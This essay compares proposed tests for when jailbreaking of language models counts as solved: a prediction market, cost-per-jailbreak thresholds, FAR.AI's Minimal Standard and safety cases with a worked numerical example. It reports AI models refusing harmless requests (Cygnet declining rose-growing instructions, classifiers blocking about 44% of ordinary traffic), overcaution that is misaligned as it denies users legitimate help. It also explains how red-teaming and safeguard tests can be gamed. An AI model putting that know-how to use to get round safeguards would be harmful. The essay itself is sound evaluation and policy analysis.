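Pressman opened his market after davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, publicly predicted that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of 2024. Davidad cited new work on circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's activations.

According to Pressman's paraphrase, davidad would call jailbreaking solved if a developer could put a model with dangerous capabilities behind an API and be reasonably certain that customers wouldn't bring out those capabilities. This test is easier to meet than Carlini's because the model stays on the developer's servers and only dangerous capabilities matter. Pressman also required only a solution in principle. He doubted that companies would deploy one immediately, because jailbreaks did little damage at the time and users disliked overzealous restrictions.

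The market would resolve to "yes" if three people with relevant expertise and a reputation for balance said publicly that jailbreaks had been solved in principle. Pressman named nine people who would qualify, including himself, davidad, Jan Leike and Neel Nanda, but did not limit the list to them. One trader, Charles Foster, pointed out that Pressman and davidad had both bet on "yes". Pressman offered to sell his shares and promised to write a full blog post defending the verdict if he counted himself as one of the three.

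The traders disagreed mainly about usefulness. In September 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reported that three models remained unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants, and that all three used circuit breakers and related techniques. Another trader objected that Cygnet, a family of models built to resist jailbreaks, also refused harmless requests, such as one for step-by-step instructions for growing roses. He wanted the competition's leaderboard to include a helpfulness score. Foster then proposed ruling out any solution that made a model generally useless. The reply was that the model must be as usable as people expect ChatGPT to be, and that a company must be willing to deploy it.

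Foster had also asked whether a company could pass by banning anyone who tried to jailbreak its model. Pressman's definition seems to allow this, since it concerns only what customers manage to get out of the model. But a ban comes after an attempt, so it helps only if most attempts fail.

On December 17, 2024, two weeks before the deadline, traders in the market gave "yes" a 4% chance. AISI's report a year later also suggests that davidad was too optimistic, although the systems AISI bypassed were already deployed, and his prediction could have come true through a method no company had yet adopted.

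A test based on expert opinion can fail even if the experts are honest. Three respected people might well have endorsed one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke if they had read only its original evaluation. Pressman seems to have seen part of this problem, since he wrote that a real solution should produce fairly broad agreement and that having to hunt for three supporters would be a bad sign.

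### A minimum price for a jailbreak

A test could instead require that finding a universal jailbreak take at least a certain number of expert hours or amount of money. Vassilev's goal that new exploits should cost more than attackers can afford is a test of this kind, but it doesn't specify an amount. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that if developers and governments set numerical thresholds for measured safeguard strength, they can decide openly whether to release a model.

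FAR.AI's leaderboard report comes close to setting such thresholds. Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if finding a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs $500 to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. They use these labels to describe results and don't say that a strong safeguard is good enough.

Whether a $5,000 pass mark is high enough depends on the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice, or "lone wolf", as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice could pay $5,000 for a jailbreak and have most of the money left. The pass mark would have to be nearer $30,000 to stop novices, and far higher to stop a government.

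FAR.AI's test can't currently show that a model meets a $30,000 mark, because the lower limit it gives when no attack works is only $14,200. That limit grows in proportion to the number of failed attacks, so the same model would clear $30,000, without any improvement by its developer, if FAR.AI tried a little over twice as many random attacks and all of them failed.

A developer could also raise the measured cost by raising its prices. FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro at $307. If Google doubled what it charges for the model, the cost would rise to $614 and the rating would go from weak to moderate. A threshold in hours or attempts avoids this problem, although automation makes hours harder to interpret.

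A developer can also make such a test easier to pass by blocking legitimate users. Anthropic's prototype classifiers would have passed a 3,000-hour test while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A test of attacker effort therefore needs a limit on how often the system refuses legitimate questions, preferably measured on questions about the subject the safeguards cover.

Finding a jailbreak can also take much more effort than obtaining one. If an expert spends 1,000 hours on a technique and then posts it on a forum, everyone else can use it for free. A better measure is the least effort or money needed to obtain a working jailbreak, including by buying one. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper tracks the price directly. It pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to a level that a novice might pay.

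How long a jailbreak lasts matters too. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 and the developer blocks it after two weeks, an attacker who needs the model's help for six months would have to buy about 13 of them, for a total of $65,000. If the developer took six months to respond, the attacker would need only one. Two safeguards with the same price per jailbreak can therefore give very different protection, so a cost test should specify how long the attacker gets access for that price.

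### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

A developer meets the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, by using reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack from a defined set reliably gets usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. In its tests, FAR.AI counts an attack as reliable if it gets such help on at least 75% of the requests in a subject.

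The attacks all come from the 67-component toolkit behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, so they are static. Timm and colleagues leave adaptive attacks for later versions.

Timm and colleagues set the standard at this level because a developer can find and block any attack that a tester can find automatically and with few resources, and because other companies already use publicly described defences that work. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, using separate input and output filters that consider the whole conversation, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks. They acknowledge that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security.

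A developer could pass FAR.AI's test without meeting the standard, because the standard applies to every easily discovered attack in the set and the test samples only 1,500 out of more than 100 million. The threshold also allows serious failures. An attack that works on 53 of a subject's 72 requests doesn't count, though a determined attacker might need far fewer than 53 answers.

A model could meet FAR.AI's standard and still have problems the tests don't detect. FAR.AI tests models in ordinary conversation, not as agents with tools, though an attacker might use an agent to break into a network. The tests also include no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss any chemistry would get a perfect score on chemical weapons. The attack techniques are mostly public and developers can train against them, so a pass is little evidence that a model would resist other attacks. FAR.AI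 plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so any report of a pass should include the version number.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Timm and colleagues contrast their standard with a full safety case, which they say requires deep modelling of the risk. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For misuse, the paper describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low.

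This is the most permissive test in one respect, because a model with known jailbreaks can pass. It is also the most demanding in the evidence it requires. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
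3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders either gather it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, then share the reasoning with relevant outsiders and ideally publish a version of it.

Clymer and colleagues, who include AISI staff, apply these steps in a full example for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how long they take. The developer measures account bans separately, since constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. Testers keep their accounts when the system would have banned them, but the developer adds time to their totals. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account past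 the identity checks.

The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces the danger. Let p(t) be the chance that someone who spends time t on an attack succeeds with the help of an unprotected model. If he needs time h of useful work with the model and has to spend a further time e on getting past the safeguards, then

p_safeguarded(h + e) = p(h)

So if safeguards turn one month's work into three, an attacker's chance after three months is what it would have been after one. The developer averages these chances over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend, multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. (The paper's printed formula for that last risk uses the success rates of people helped by the unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, because the text describes a world in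 which nobody has deployed the model.)

Developers were already using parts of this approach in mid-2025, when the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members first test whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum gave no common pass mark and said that whether the risk is acceptable depends on how the company deploys the model and on the wider risk landscape. Some developers had begun to explore documents modelled on safety cases.

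### A safety case with invented numbers

Suppose a developer worries about novices who want to carry out one kind of large-scale attack. Every number in this example is invented. Experts estimate ten attempts a year. The developer promises that its model will add no more than 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

The red team finds that for every hour of useful help, a tester spends two hours getting past the safeguards. An attacker with nine months therefore gets as much help from the safeguarded model as an unprotected one would give him in three. An attacker with one month gets about ten days' worth, which the experts think is too little for him to succeed.

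| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.065% | 0.96% | 0.13% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.0065 | 0.096 | 0.013 |

The unprotected model would add about 0.09 successful attacks a year, or one every 11 years, so the developer can't release it. The safeguarded model would add 0.0065, or about one every 150 years, which is within the limit. The safeguards in this example are far from impenetrable, but they require enough extra effort that most people give up before succeeding.

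Now suppose that once a year someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards do nothing until the developer fixes them. If the fix takes a month, the model adds roughly

0.0895 × 1/12 + 0.0065 × 11/12 ≈ 0.013

successful attacks that year, which is over the limit. If the fix takes a week, it adds about 0.008, which is within it. This estimate is crude, because attackers need time to make use of a jailbreak and also keep what they learned from it after the fix. Clymer and colleagues simulate attempts that are already under way when a jailbreak appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month is quick enough. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too slow, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

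The conclusion is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the safeguarded model would add 0.013 successful attacks even if no jailbreak leaked, and would fail the test. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

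A developer who wanted to pass could instead choose convenient values, hire a weak red team, or hire one whose members own shares in the company and would lose money if the release were delayed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources, own no shares, and earn large rewards for success. They also want the developer to avoid training the safeguards on the red team's prompts, apart from the routine patching that would happen in real use, because the safeguards might otherwise stop only those testers.

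A test can also give a good result by leaving out a dangerous group. The example covers novices following one path to one kind of harm, and it depends on a separate claim that the model adds no significant risk in any other way. Experts have to support that claim with tests of the model's capabilities. That claim is harder to defend for cyberattacks, which have too many routes to harm for any list of requests to represent.

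A developer can make a sound safety case without making jailbreaks any harder. If hospitals and power companies fix their software faster, a successful jailbreak does less damage, and the estimated risk falls. Clymer and colleagues discuss this kind of argument but don't include it in their example. It may justify releasing a model, but it isn't evidence that jailbreaking has been solved.

### How the tests compare

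| Test | Domain covered | Attacker assumed | Is usefulness protected? | Duration | Independence of the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | Everything the developer forbids | Anyone, with unlimited effort | No | Forever | Not specified |
| Carlini's criterion | Anything the model isn't supposed to do, including through prompt injection | Researchers who can study the weights | Not mentioned | "A while" after release | High, since it relies on outside research and general opinion |
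| Pressman's market | Dangerous capabilities of a hosted model | Customers of the hosted model | Yes, after the discussion in the comments | One judgement at the end of 2024 | Mixed, since Pressman chose the experts, could be one of them, and had placed a bet |
| Cost threshold | Whichever subjects the tester chooses | Someone with a stated budget and tools | Only with an added limit on over-refusal | The tested version | Depends on who runs the test |
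| Minimal Standard 1.0 | Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | An outsider with mostly public, static techniques | No | The tested version, with later revisions of the standard | FAR.AI runs the test, not the developer |
| Clymer and colleagues' safety case | One path to one kind of harm | A novice with less than $30,000 | Not part of the claim | As long as the model is in use | The developer writes it; AISI recommends outside evidence or review |

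The order from strict to permissive is only approximate. A small model that knows nothing dangerous could have an acceptable safety case based on its inability to cause harm, yet fail the Minimal Standard, because FAR.AI counts detailed answers without checking whether the instructions would work. A very capable model could meet the Minimal Standard but lack an acceptable safety case if an expert could jailbreak it in a day and one success would be catastrophic.

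Pressman's market is the only test that protects usefulness, and it does so only because traders complained about the roses. A developer could do well on most of the other tests by making its model refuse more requests, so anyone who claims to have passed one should also report the share of legitimate requests that the same version blocked during the test.
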